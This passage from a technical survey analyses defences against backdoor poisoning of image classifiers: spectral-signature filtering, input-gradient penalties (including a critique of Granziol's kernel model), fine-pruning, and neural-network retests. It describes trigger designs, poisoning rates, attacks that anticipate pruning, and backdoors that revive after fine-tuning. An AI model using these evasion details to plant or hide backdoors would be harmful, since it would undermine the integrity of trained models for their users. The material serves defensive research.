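Tran et al. mainly wanted to find the poisoned pictures after training. For each class, their method takes the values that a late layer computes for every training picture with that label, subtracts their average, and finds the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned pictures tend to lie far out along this direction because the network has learned to respond strongly to the trigger. Tran et al. call this a spectral signature. The defender deletes the pictures that lie furthest out, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have added, and trains a new network on the rest.

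With 250 poisoned pictures, this brought attack success to within 1.5 points of the rate for a network trained without poisoned data. In the worst case the filter missed 57 poisoned pictures, but these were too few to plant the backdoor again. Clean accuracy stayed at 92 to 93%.

The method has more trouble finding poisoned pictures when there are fewer of them, as a lemma by Tran and colleagues shows. The filter is certain to separate poisoned pictures from clean ones if the distance between their averages is at least √(6/ε) times σ, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction. That distance is about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 15σ when 2.5% is. Hayase and colleagues found that the filter failed against their one-pixel attack when there were between about 64 and 256 poisoned pictures, although the attack could still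 work in much of that range. Their own method estimates how the clean pictures vary, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much, and then rescales the data so that clean pictures vary equally in every direction. In the same test, it removed the backdoor at every level of poisoning.

Filters like these need access to the training data, and a smoothness penalty has the advantage that it doesn't have to identify poisoned pictures. But the filters barely reduce clean accuracy, so a penalty that reduces it by several points needs another advantage to justify the loss.

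### Trigger size in a linear model

In the earlier linear example, a weight penalty worked best against the smallest triggers. The same reasoning applies to any trigger. If the trigger changes a picture by δ, it moves a score with weights *w* by *w*·δ, which is at most ‖*w*‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂. A trigger that has to move the score by *s* therefore needs

$$\|w\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{s^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

For a linear score, a penalty on the squared slope is the same as weight decay, which penalises ‖*w*‖². The table shows the smallest possible value for *s* = 5.

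| Trigger | Squared size of δ | Smallest squared norm of *w* |
|---|---|---|
| One grey pixel, black to white | 1 | 25 |
| One colour pixel, black to white | 3 | 8.3 |
| All 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture, by 8/255 each | 3.02 | 8.3 |
| Four grey pixels, black to white | 4 | 6.25 |
| 10×10 grey patch, black to white | 100 | 0.25 |

The patch needs a hundredth of what the single pixel needs. A penalty strong enough to rule out the pixel may hardly affect the patch, and an attacker who knows about the penalty can use a larger trigger. In the third row, a faint pattern over the whole picture is about as hard to learn as one bright colour pixel, so the number of pixels matters less than the ℓ2 size of the change.

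Some experiments support the prediction about size. When Cinà and colleagues doubled the side length of their triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their classifiers learned the triggers faster. However, size mattered most in the less regularised classifiers, whereas the calculation suggests it should matter most under a strong penalty. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers also took features from another network as input instead of pixels, so the calculation applies directly only to the MNIST results.

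Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, saw a similar difference in neural networks without a smoothness penalty. They tried to plant a small trigger and a larger one for each of ten classes in five networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The small trigger did no better than chance in 19 of 50 attempts, and the larger one in 2 of 50. Small triggers can therefore be hard to learn in ordinary training too, so when one fails under a penalty, the penalty may not be the only cause.

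### Granziol's kernel model

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied input-gradient penalties against backdoors both in theory and on CIFAR. The paper is a single-author preprint from February 2026. Its theory uses kernel ridge regression, which scores a new picture by comparing it with each of the *n* training pictures:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

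The kernel *k* measures how similar two pictures are, *K* is the table of similarities among the training pictures, and λ keeps the coefficients α small. Granziol treats this as an exact model of very wide neural networks. Real networks have limited width and learn their own similarity measure, so the model is only a guide to them.

The most important kernel in the paper is the Gaussian, *k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖²/2ℓ²). Similarity is 1 for identical pictures and decreases with distance at a rate set by the length scale ℓ. A longer length scale gives a smoother function.

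Granziol assumes that the *m* poisoned pictures all lie close to one point ζ, and that they outweigh every other picture near the trigger. If *y*ₜ is the attacker's label, written as a number, the score of a triggered test picture *x*₀ then moves by

$$\Delta f(x_0)=k(x_0,\zeta)\;y_t\;\frac{m}{n\lambda+m}$$

Suppose that *n*λ is 100 and *x*₀ is very close to ζ. Each additional poisoned picture then moves the score less than the one before. Ten poisoned pictures move it 9% of the way to the attacker's label, 100 move it halfway, and 1,000 move it 91% of the way.

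#### A backdoor that leaves no visible curvature

The same assumptions give the slope at the triggered picture. If *r* is the distance from *x*₀ to ζ,

$$\|\nabla f(x_0)\|_2^2=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,\big(\Delta f(x_0)\big)^2$$

The poisoned pictures create a smooth peak in the score, and a triggered picture near the top has nearly the full height but almost no slope. With ℓ = 1, *r* = 0.1 and a shift of 0.9, the slope is 0.09. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime because the triggered test picture is nearly a copy of the poisoned training pictures. A linear model has no such regime because its slope is the same everywhere.

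This matters for a detector that looks for directions in which the loss curves sharply as the input changes. In the near-clone regime, the backdoor works but the detector finds no such direction. Granziol's theorem does not fully support his description of these attacks as provably undetectable by spectral methods. For a squared loss, the curvature is the sum of a term that comes from the slope of *f* and a term equal to the remaining error times the curvature of *f*. The theorem leaves out the second term, which at a peak of *f* is small only if the model already fits the label closely. The theorem also concerns curvature in the input, so it does not cover the method of Tran and his co-authors, which looks at how the values in a late layer vary.

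Granziol argues that poisoned CIFAR pictures become near-copies of one another inside the network, even though their pixels differ. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, the average features of the nine non-target classes were at distances of 5.1 to 6.2 from those of the target class. Adding the trigger reduced those distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. This supports the assumption that poisoned pictures are near-copies, though Granziol did not measure how much the remaining differences affect the theory.

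#### The effect of the penalty

The defence adds the input-gradient penalty from the previous section to the training loss, with strength κ:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L]\;+\;\frac{\kappa}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$$

In the kernel model, this changes the equation for the coefficients to (*K* + λ*I* + κ*G*)α = *y*, where *G* collects the slopes of the kernel at the training pictures. Granziol measures the model's capacity to fit data by its effective degrees of freedom:

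$$\mathrm{df}(\kappa)=\mathrm{tr}\big[K\,(K+\lambda I+\kappa G)^{-1}\big]$$

This number always falls as κ rises. If *K* and *G* share the same directions, a pattern with strength *k* and steepness *g* contributes *k*/(*k* + λ + κ*g*). Take *k* = 1 and λ = 0.1. Without the penalty every such pattern contributes 0.91. With κ = 1, a steep pattern with *g* = 1 contributes 0.48, while a gentle one with *g* = 0.01 still contributes 0.90. (Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity expresses the related idea that a backdoor needs room beyond the real task.)

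Granziol concludes that the trade-off between safety and performance is unavoidable, but his theorem shows only that the model fits its training data less closely, which doesn't necessarily make it worse on new data. His broader claim, that no defence can remove poisoning without giving up expressive power, doesn't follow either. Tran and his co-authors removed backdoors by deleting suspicious pictures and retraining the same kind of network, with no loss of clean accuracy.

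The theory also switches between two penalties: the kernel equation penalises the slope of *f* itself, while the other penalty is on the gradient of the loss. As with cross-entropy, the gradient of a squared loss can be tiny where *f* is steep if the model fits the label well. A deep network that fits its poisoned pictures well could therefore avoid much of the penalty that the theory describes.

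According to another theorem, the penalty makes the network's sensitivity in the trigger's direction decay exponentially during training. The proof covers only the penalty's contribution to training and omits the loss on the data, which is what makes the network learn the backdoor.

#### Length scale and trigger size

For the Gaussian kernel, Granziol shows that the penalty acts like a longer length scale ℓ. By his own formulas, this makes the near-clone regime easier to reach, because the regime requires *r* to be much smaller than ℓ. He says, however, that it makes the regime harder to reach.

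A longer length scale can still weaken a backdoor, for a reason that his assumptions exclude. It makes the model treat a clean picture and its triggered copy as more similar, so the correctly labelled clean pictures pull the score back. A single grey pixel lowers the similarity to 0.61 when ℓ = 1 but only to 0.995 when ℓ = 10, where the model can hardly give the two pictures different answers. A 10×10 patch at ℓ = 10 again gives 0.61, so the patch is as easy to learn at ℓ = 10 as the pixel is at ℓ = 1. The patch's squared size is a hundred times the pixel's, as in the linear model.

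When Cinà and his co-authors made this kernel smoother, their support vector machines learned backdoors more slowly and had a higher loss on triggered images. They changed the kernel directly rather than using a gradient penalty, but their results support the link between length scale and backdoors.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR

Granziol's MNIST experiment used a linear model and a square of four white pixels as the trigger. The model had about 85% accuracy on clean data, and attack success rose gradually with the share of poisoned data. A formula for adding one new feature to a linear regression predicted the poisoned model's weights almost exactly. The experiment supports his account of how a linear model learns a backdoor but does not test the penalty.

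The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments did test it, on a residual network with 110 layers. The trigger was a small L, which covers three pixels in the code printed with the paper. Granziol varied the share of poisoned pictures from 0.1% to 3% and trained with several values of κ. (The code penalises the gradient of the average loss over a batch of pictures, which divides the penalty by the batch size, so the large values of κ below are less extreme than they look.)

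Attack success rose with the share of poisoned pictures and fell as κ increased. Each increase in κ also lowered clean accuracy. Data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training pictures) did not stop the backdoor by itself, but when it was combined with the penalty, the attacker needed to poison a much larger share of the pictures. The reason is not obvious, because the printed code adds the trigger after the cropping and flipping, so augmentation would not move it.

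The clearest numbers are for 2% poisoning with augmentation, under what Granziol calls the stochastic attack. In this attack, the attacker controls the training pipeline and adds the trigger to a new random selection of images in every epoch.

| Epochs | κ | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% |
| 90 | 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% |
| 90 | 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% |
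| 450 | 10,000 | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 450 | 30,000 | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 450 | 100,000 | 79.05% | 70.68% |

One setting nearly stopped the attack, with a success rate of 6.63%. That may be little more than ordinary error, since the clean networks that Tran and his co-authors trained also gave the target label to as many as 8% of triggered pictures. But this network classified only 75.17% of clean pictures correctly. The table has no row for κ = 0 and does not name the dataset, so it is unclear exactly how much the penalty reduced accuracy. If the dataset is CIFAR-10, as the accuracies suggest, the residual network that Tran and his co-authors used was about 17 percentage points more accurate.

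Training for 450 epochs instead of 90 raised that network's clean accuracy by 3.9 points, which Granziol gives as about 2%. It also raised the backdoor's success rate from 6.63% to 70.68%. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem that predicts that sensitivity in the trigger's direction steadily shrinks. The attack itself may be part of the cause. When 2% of pictures carry the trigger in each epoch and the selection keeps changing, a given picture outside the target class has about an 84% chance of carrying it at least once in 90 epochs, and almost certainly does in 450.

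Granziol writes in his abstract that the penalty and augmentation together suppress poisoning, which is true of the 90-epoch network with the strongest penalty. He goes further in his introduction and conclusion, where he writes that longer training improves the balance between accuracy and safety. The table supports this only weakly. Longer training gave 1.4 points more clean accuracy at an attack success rate of about 82%, and lowered attack success by only 1.3 points at a clean accuracy of about 79%. He also writes that the combination produces the first known networks that are "immune to data poisoning". However, every network trained for 450 epochs had an attack success rate of at least 70%, and the one network that came close to immunity had the lowest clean accuracy of all six. The table gives no spread over repeated runs.

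Granziol also varied the attack. When he fixed the poisoned pictures in advance, as an attacker who can only tamper with the data must, attack success was slightly lower and the pattern was similar. He also tried a trigger that warps the whole picture very slightly, and the penalty lowered this attack's success by more than it lowered clean accuracy. By the linear calculation, a change spread over the whole picture can have a large ℓ2 size, so this is mild evidence that the penalty also works against triggers that aren't tiny. But Granziol did not vary the size of either trigger, which would have tested the prediction directly.

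The penalty sometimes made a surviving backdoor easier to detect. Granziol compared the trigger with the directions in which the loss curves most, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With 2% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the best match was 0.38 without the penalty and 0.95 with κ = 10,000. The penalty presumably reduced the network's ordinary curvature more than the trigger's, which made the trigger easier to distinguish. At lower levels of poisoning, attacks often succeeded before the trigger became visible in these directions.

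Granziol reports no adaptive attack, so the experiments show how the penalty performs against attackers who don't know about it. The calculation above suggests testing a larger trigger first. Another useful test would be to poison more of the data, because attack success rises with the poisoned share in all of his settings.

### A smoother function around the trigger

Grosse and colleagues had also studied smoothness and backdoors, but they measured the function around the triggered pictures themselves. They found that it was unusually smooth there and named the effect backdoor smoothing. They had expected it might be unusually rough, since a triggered frog still lies close to ordinary frogs that should have a different label.

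Their measure adds random Gaussian noise to a picture 250 times and records how often the network predicts each class. If *p_k* is the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to class *k*, the measure is the entropy

$$W=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

It is zero if every copy gets the same label, 0.69 if two classes get half the copies each, and 2.30 if ten classes are equally common. A low value means the prediction is stable.

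*W* was close to zero for pictures with a working trigger, far lower than for clean pictures. A pattern that the network had not seen in training did not have this effect. *W* was lower when the network had learned a backdoor better, and its correlation with attack success was −0.77 on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 on Fashion-MNIST. A statistical test based on *W* distinguished pictures with a working trigger from the rest almost perfectly on both datasets.

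The CIFAR-10 result may exaggerate the difference. Grosse and her co-authors deliberately stopped training those networks at about 60% clean accuracy, so many clean images were probably close to a decision boundary and changed class easily under noise. But the test worked just as well on their Fashion-MNIST networks, which were about 90% accurate.

Smoothness around a pattern does not prove that someone planted it. Grosse and her co-authors ran Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for patterns that make a network assign every picture to one class, on networks with and without backdoors. All the patterns it found produced the same smoothness, including those from clean networks. The researchers leave open whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that works without this smoothness.

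### Steepness between the clean and the triggered picture

The penalty could still help even though these results suggest that the function is already smooth where the backdoor operates, because *W* and the input gradient measure different things. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR picture by about 5.5 in ℓ2, a large change, but it typically alters any single value by only about 0.1, so it barely affects a trigger of one bright pixel. The network can therefore be stable under such noise and still change its answer when someone removes the trigger. *W* also depends only on the predicted class, so it can be zero when the scores are changing quickly but one class is far ahead.

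Granziol's near-clone regime predicts something close to what Grosse and her co-authors measured, because it places triggered pictures on top of a hill, where the slope is small. The steep part lies between the triggered pictures and the clean ones. If a trigger of size ‖δ‖ moves a score by *s*, the average slope along the straight line from the clean picture to the triggered one is at least *s*/‖δ‖, even in a deep network. For one grey pixel and *s* = 5, the slope must reach 5 somewhere on that line.

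A penalty at the training pictures may never measure that slope. Suppose that *x* is the brightness of the trigger pixel, from 0 to 1, and two ReLU neurons add this to the target class's score:

$$25\max(0,\ x-0.4)\;-\;25\max(0,\ x-0.6)$$

The sum is 0 up to *x* = 0.4, rises to 5 at *x* = 0.6, and stays there. Its slope is 25 between those points and zero elsewhere. In MNIST the corner pixel is black in every clean digit and white in every triggered one, so no training picture has a value in between. The backdoor therefore works perfectly without adding to the slope at any training picture. Photographs are harder for the attacker because many have a medium value at any given pixel, and the penalty would include the slope there. A penalty on the weights would apply to the two neurons on either dataset.

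The example shows that such a solution exists, but training may not find it. Granziol's results are consistent with the penalty making the backdoor harder to learn, and with the network learning it anyway after more training. Gu and colleagues used no penalty, but some of the networks they attacked had a similar structure. In their MNIST networks, some filters in the first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network with a backdoor, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active if and only if the trigger was present. A ReLU neuron that stays inactive on clean pictures contributes nothing to the input gradients for those pictures, so penalising those gradients can't weaken it.

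## Fine-pruning: removing neurons that clean data leaves idle

A defender with some clean data can run it through the network and delete the neurons that hardly respond. If the backdoor depends on those neurons, this removes it with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) turned this idea into a defence in *Fine-Pruning* and tested it on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition.

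"Fine-Pruning: Defending Against Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" considers a user who pays an outside company to train a network. The company is the attacker, and it controls the training data, the training procedure and the final weights. The user has some clean data that the attacker never sees, and accepts the network only if it is accurate on that data.

### The idle-neuron hypothesis

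Liu and his co-authors assumed that the spare capacity a backdoor needs consists of particular neurons that are idle on clean inputs and activate when the trigger is present. Manoj and Blum's theorem does not imply this, since a network could spread what it memorises over neurons that it also uses on clean inputs.

As evidence for the hypothesis, Liu and colleagues found neurons dedicated to the trigger in a face network and a speech network, as Gu and colleagues had in a traffic-sign network. Liu's group averaged the activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer over clean inputs and then over triggered ones, counting all the outputs of one filter as one neuron. In the face network, some neurons that were almost inactive on clean faces responded clearly to triggered ones. These measurements show that such neurons exist, but testing whether the backdoor needs them requires deleting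 them.

### Deleting neurons in order of activity

The full defence has four steps:

1. Run clean data through the network and record the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the least active neuron and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Repeat until clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, which was 4% in the experiments.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data, with a small learning rate.

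Liu and his co-authors pruned only the last convolutional layer because deleting a neuron there affects the network's behaviour more than deleting one in an earlier layer.

Fine-pruning was tested on three backdoors that other researchers had designed. The first made a face network, which recognised 1,283 people, identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. In a network that recognised spoken digits, a noise pattern made the network output the next digit up. The third network distinguished stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and a Post-it note on the sign made it choose one of the two wrong classes.

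Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first deletions changed nothing, because those neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Once 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, attack success dropped sharply while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Finally, clean accuracy began to fall. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and so has to keep pruning until clean accuracy falls.

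With the 4% limit, pruning without fine-tuning lowered attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. These results support the hypothesis that backdoors rely on neurons that clean data leaves idle, most clearly for faces. The traffic-sign backdoor, triggered by a Post-it note, still worked about a third of the time, so it probably did not depend entirely on idle neurons.

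### An attacker who anticipates pruning

Liu and his co-authors then tested pruning against an adaptive attacker, which few defences of the time had faced. They found that a backdoor can use the same neurons as normal behaviour. In a face-recognition network with such a backdoor, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were idle on both clean and triggered faces, so they played no part in the backdoor. Both kinds of face activated the same remaining neurons.

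Pruning by activity then failed on all three tasks. For faces, attack success fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. For speech, cutting attack success to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. For traffic signs, attack success stayed high no matter how many neurons were pruned.

As Liu and colleagues point out, the output of a ReLU neuron can be any positive number, so a network can represent the trigger by how strongly a neuron responds rather than by which neurons respond. A trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. Measuring each neuron's average activity on clean data would not detect either kind of trigger.

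### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on clean data might seem enough to make a network forget a backdoor, but there is a reason why it can fail when the backdoor uses idle neurons. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives inputs *h* through weights *w*, with a constant term *b*, and passes its output on through a weight *v*:

$$z = w\cdot h + b,\qquad a=\max(0,z)$$

If *g* is the derivative of the loss with respect to the value that *v* feeds into, the gradients for the two sets of weights are

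$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=g\,a,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=g\,v\,h\ \text{ if } z>0,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

When *z* is negative on every clean input, both gradients are zero, so the loss on clean data never changes the neuron's weights. Pruning deletes such neurons, and fine-tuning then recovers the lost accuracy on clean data. If the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task, pruning misses it, but fine-tuning can change those neurons' weights because clean inputs activate them.

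The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success. "Ordinary" means an attacker who doesn't anticipate pruning.

| Task and attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces, anticipates pruning | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
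| Speech, anticipates pruning | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, anticipates pruning | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Fine-pruning almost eliminated the face and speech backdoors, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. For traffic signs, it reduced attack success from 99% to 29% against an ordinary attacker and from 90% to 37% against an attacker who anticipates pruning.

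For traffic signs, any wrong class counts as a success for the attacker, so attack success is measured differently, as the share of the network's clean accuracy that the trigger removes. With no defence, the network correctly classified less than 1% of the signs with a Post-it note in the ordinary case and about 8% in the other. After fine-pruning, it classified about 62% and about 55% correctly. Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with the backdoor, since the note covers part of the sign.

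The gradient explanation fits the traffic-sign results best. Fine-tuning alone hardly affected the ordinary backdoor there, but it more than halved the success of the one that shared neurons. The explanation fits the face results badly, because fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor even though that network's idle neurons were easy to see. Fine-tuning can also change earlier layers, which may have altered the signal those neurons received.

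The speech results are also puzzling. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against an attacker who anticipates pruning, but in their speech test fine-tuning left attack success at 52% and fine-pruning reduced it to 0%. If pruning had removed only irrelevant neurons, it should not have made such a difference. Perhaps it went far enough to remove some of the shared neurons.

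Each defence's score was its clean accuracy minus the attack's success rate, so higher is better. On speech recognition, fine-pruning scored 0.968 against the ordinary attacker and 0.986 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-tuning alone scored 0.555 and 0.468. Fine-pruning took only minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days.

But neither attacker had planned for the fine-tuning step. Liu and his co-authors could not rule out that an attacker who did might supply weights from which fine-tuning on clean data would reach a solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would remove the backdoor, but it would also erase what the network had learned about the task, so the defender would in effect be training from scratch.

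### Retests on other backdoors

Fine-pruning needs only the network's weights and a small clean dataset. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2024) benchmarked sixteen ways of removing backdoors from image classifiers under these conditions, in 122,236 experiments. The protection varied considerably between settings, and most newer methods were not substantially better overall than two seminal ones. A method's success against three backdoors is therefore weak evidence that it will work against another.

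In November 2025, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues published a more detailed retest in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. They planted six backdoors in ResNet-18 networks by poisoning 10% of the training data, using CIFAR-10, GTSRB (43 classes of traffic sign) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The defender had clean data equal to 5% of the training set. For fine-pruning, they deleted the 20% of neurons least active on clean data and fine-tuned for 50 epochs.

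The BadNets and Trojan triggers were small sunflower pictures stamped on the image. Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and IAB and Lira generate a different trigger for each image. Before the defence, every backdoor worked at least 97% of the time. The table shows attack success after fine-pruning.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
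| BadNets | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.94% |
| Trojan | 2.11% | 99.99% | 99.12% |
| Blend | 13.96% | 97.84% | 0.43% |
| WaNet | 0.79% | 10.79% | 0.17% |
| IAB | 0.32% | 75.58% | 0.09% |
| Lira | 0.24% | 7.99% | 0.32% |

The BadNets trigger was the simplest and the hardest to remove. It survived on all three datasets, even though it is a visible object stamped on a picture, much like the sunglasses and Post-it note triggers of 2018. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the more elaborate triggers stopped working.

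However, this was a weaker form of fine-pruning than the original. In the 2018 experiments, attack success collapsed only after pruning had removed at least 68% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, so deleting 20% may remove only neurons that do nothing. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about half a point at most, which suggests that a defender following the original stopping rule could have pruned further. The comparison also omits plain fine-tuning, which may have caused most of the successes. The table shows that fine-pruning with these settings is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about where the BadNets backdoor was located.

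### Backdoors that return after fine-tuning

Iwahana and his co-authors ran another experiment, with a pruning rule that does not depend on idle neurons. They started from trigger-activated changes, an existing measure of how much a neuron's activity changes when someone adds the trigger to a picture. If *fᵢ* is the activity of neuron *i* and δ the trigger, the change is the average over pictures of

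$$f_i(x+\delta)-f_i(x)$$

A defender can't compute this without the trigger, so they estimated it for the layer just before the class scores. For each class *k*, they looked for the smallest single shift *s* in that layer that would make the network assign every clean picture to *k*:

$$\min_s\ \tfrac12\|s\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(\hat x_i+s)\ \ge\ 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

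Here *x̂ᵢ* is the list of values that the layer computes for picture *i*, and *w_k* contains the weights for class *k*. A backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach, so the class with an exceptionally small shift is probably the attacker's target. This test identified the right class in all 18 ResNet-18 networks with a backdoor and raised no alarm on three clean ones. The shift for that class also resembled the changes that the trigger actually causes, so it indicates which neurons the trigger affects most.

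They again deleted 20% of the neurons, using the shift to choose them, and then fine-tuned as before. The table shows attack success after pruning and after fine-tuning.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, pruned | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | GTSRB, pruned | GTSRB, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 37.74% | 100.00% | 0.30% | 98.81% |
| Trojan | 69.89% | 97.86% | 45.74% | 99.20% |
| Blend | 43.56% | 41.59% | 56.08% | 81.07% |
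| WaNet | 36.99% | 20.22% | 69.98% | 47.00% |
| IAB | 0.32% | 1.54% | 31.11% | 11.85% |
| Lira | 87.60% | 26.02% | 6.49% | 14.04% |

Most backdoors kept much of their effect after pruning alone, and fine-tuning on clean data then revived some of them. On GTSRB, pruning nearly removed the BadNets backdoor, but fine-tuning restored it almost completely. A defender who tested the network between the two steps, even using the trigger, would have thought the backdoor was gone.

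One possible explanation is that the deleted neurons also helped the network recognise real images of the target class. Without them, the network would be less likely to predict that class for any image, so attack success would fall even though other neurons still responded to the trigger. Fine-tuning trains the network to recognise the class again and could also strengthen those other neurons. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 93.81% to 88.87% after pruning and recovered to 93.66% after fine-tuning. This is consistent with the explanation, but accuracy on the target class alone would be a better test.

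Fine-tuning did not always have this effect. On TinyImageNet, it lowered Lira's success rate from 68.37% to 0.15% and Blend's from 32.61% to 0.11%, and no backdoor had a success rate above 0.4% afterwards.

These results challenge the broader assumption that a defender only has to find the right neurons. They do not test Liu and colleagues' rule, because the neurons that respond most to a trigger may also be active on clean data. Iwahana and colleagues report that their shift identified the neurons that respond to the trigger more accurately than existing methods. Yet on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate still averaged 47.87% after they deleted those neurons and fine-tuned the network, compared with 19.57% when they deleted the least active neurons.

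The same estimate worked much better for fine-tuning than for deleting neurons. Iwahana and his co-authors added the shift to the layer's values during fine-tuning and trained the network to still give the correct label. This lowered average attack success to 2.43% on CIFAR-10, 2.39% on GTSRB and 0.41% on TinyImageNet, and reduced clean accuracy by 0.3 to 3.3 points. The result fits the explanation of why plain fine-tuning fails. The shift makes clean pictures affect the network much as the trigger would, which pushes training to change the weights that the backdoor uses.

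### Backdoors without idle neurons

Other tests used the original rule on different kinds of network. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) studied spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses instead of continuous values. The inputs were recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness as they happen, and the trigger altered the timing of those changes. The poisoning was clean-label, meaning every poisoned recording kept its correct label.

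They ranked the neurons in the layer before the output by their average firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings, and deleted the least active ones until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. Across six combinations of dataset and network, the attack success rate didn't change in three. It fell by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others, but the standard errors were 11, 14 and 27 points, so these drops may be mostly chance.

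Riaño and his co-authors explain that the network learns the trigger with neurons that it already uses for clean recordings, so no idle neuron forms. Another of their tests supports this. For two of the convolutional networks, Tran and colleagues' spectral-signature method could identify the poisoned recordings from firing rates in the same layer, but in at least one of those networks, pruning the idle neurons had no effect on the backdoor. The poisoned recordings presumably differed in how strongly they made the busy neurons fire.

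They ran only the pruning stage and expected that fine-tuning would restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. The 2018 results, in which fine-tuning helped most when the backdoor shared neurons with the normal task, give some reason to doubt this.

*CatBack* (2025) tested both stages of fine-pruning on transformers that classify rows of tabular data. It deleted up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, then fine-tuned for five epochs. In one type of network, attack success remained high. In the other, fine-pruning removed the backdoor on smaller two-class datasets but failed on a large one and on one with several classes. Too little pruning is unlikely to explain these failures, and the paper suggests that harder tasks involve more of the neurons. Liu and his co-authors had warned that they had tested only convolutional networks with ReLU, and researchers have since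 also tried fine-pruning on language models.

In object detection, deleting idle neurons can make matters worse. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a backdoor that makes a detector miss any object carrying a white patch. As they deleted more of the least active neurons, the network became worse at detecting these objects. They separately tested fine-tuning on clean pictures, which left the average precision on triggered objects below 15%, compared with about 35% for a network without the backdoor. The backdoor may suppress neurons that normally detect objects, as Liu and his co-authors had suggested a trigger could, in which case deleting idle neurons would not restore the suppressed ones.

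The idle-neuron hypothesis therefore describes only some backdoors. An attack designed to evade pruning showed this in 2018, and the results on spiking networks suggest that a backdoor can share neurons with clean data even when the attacker changes only the training data and doesn't try to evade pruning. Idle neurons are not evidence of a backdoor either, since engineers can usually delete many neurons from ordinary networks without losing accuracy. For this reason, some later methods rank neurons by their sensitivity to small changes rather than their activity.

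## Pruning the neurons most sensitive to change

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that slightly changing the neurons of a backdoored network can make it give the attacker's label on clean pictures, without any trigger. They compared three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and two with backdoors. In each network, they searched for the changes to the neurons' weights and biases that most increased the loss on clean pictures, limiting each change to a fixed percentage of the original value. At the same limit, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and in most of those errors they gave the attacker's label.

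Their explanation starts from a neuron that responds to the trigger but not to clean pictures. Suppose its weighted input on a clean picture is 1 and its constant term is −1.1. The sum is −0.1, so a ReLU neuron outputs 0. If the weights grow by 40% and the constant term shrinks by 40%, the sum becomes 1.4 − 0.66 = 0.74. The neuron now activates on the clean picture and pushes the network towards the attacker's label.

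### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang's defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), looks for neurons that can do this kind of damage and deletes them. It gives each neuron a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights, and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m\odot w,\ b)\ +\ (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

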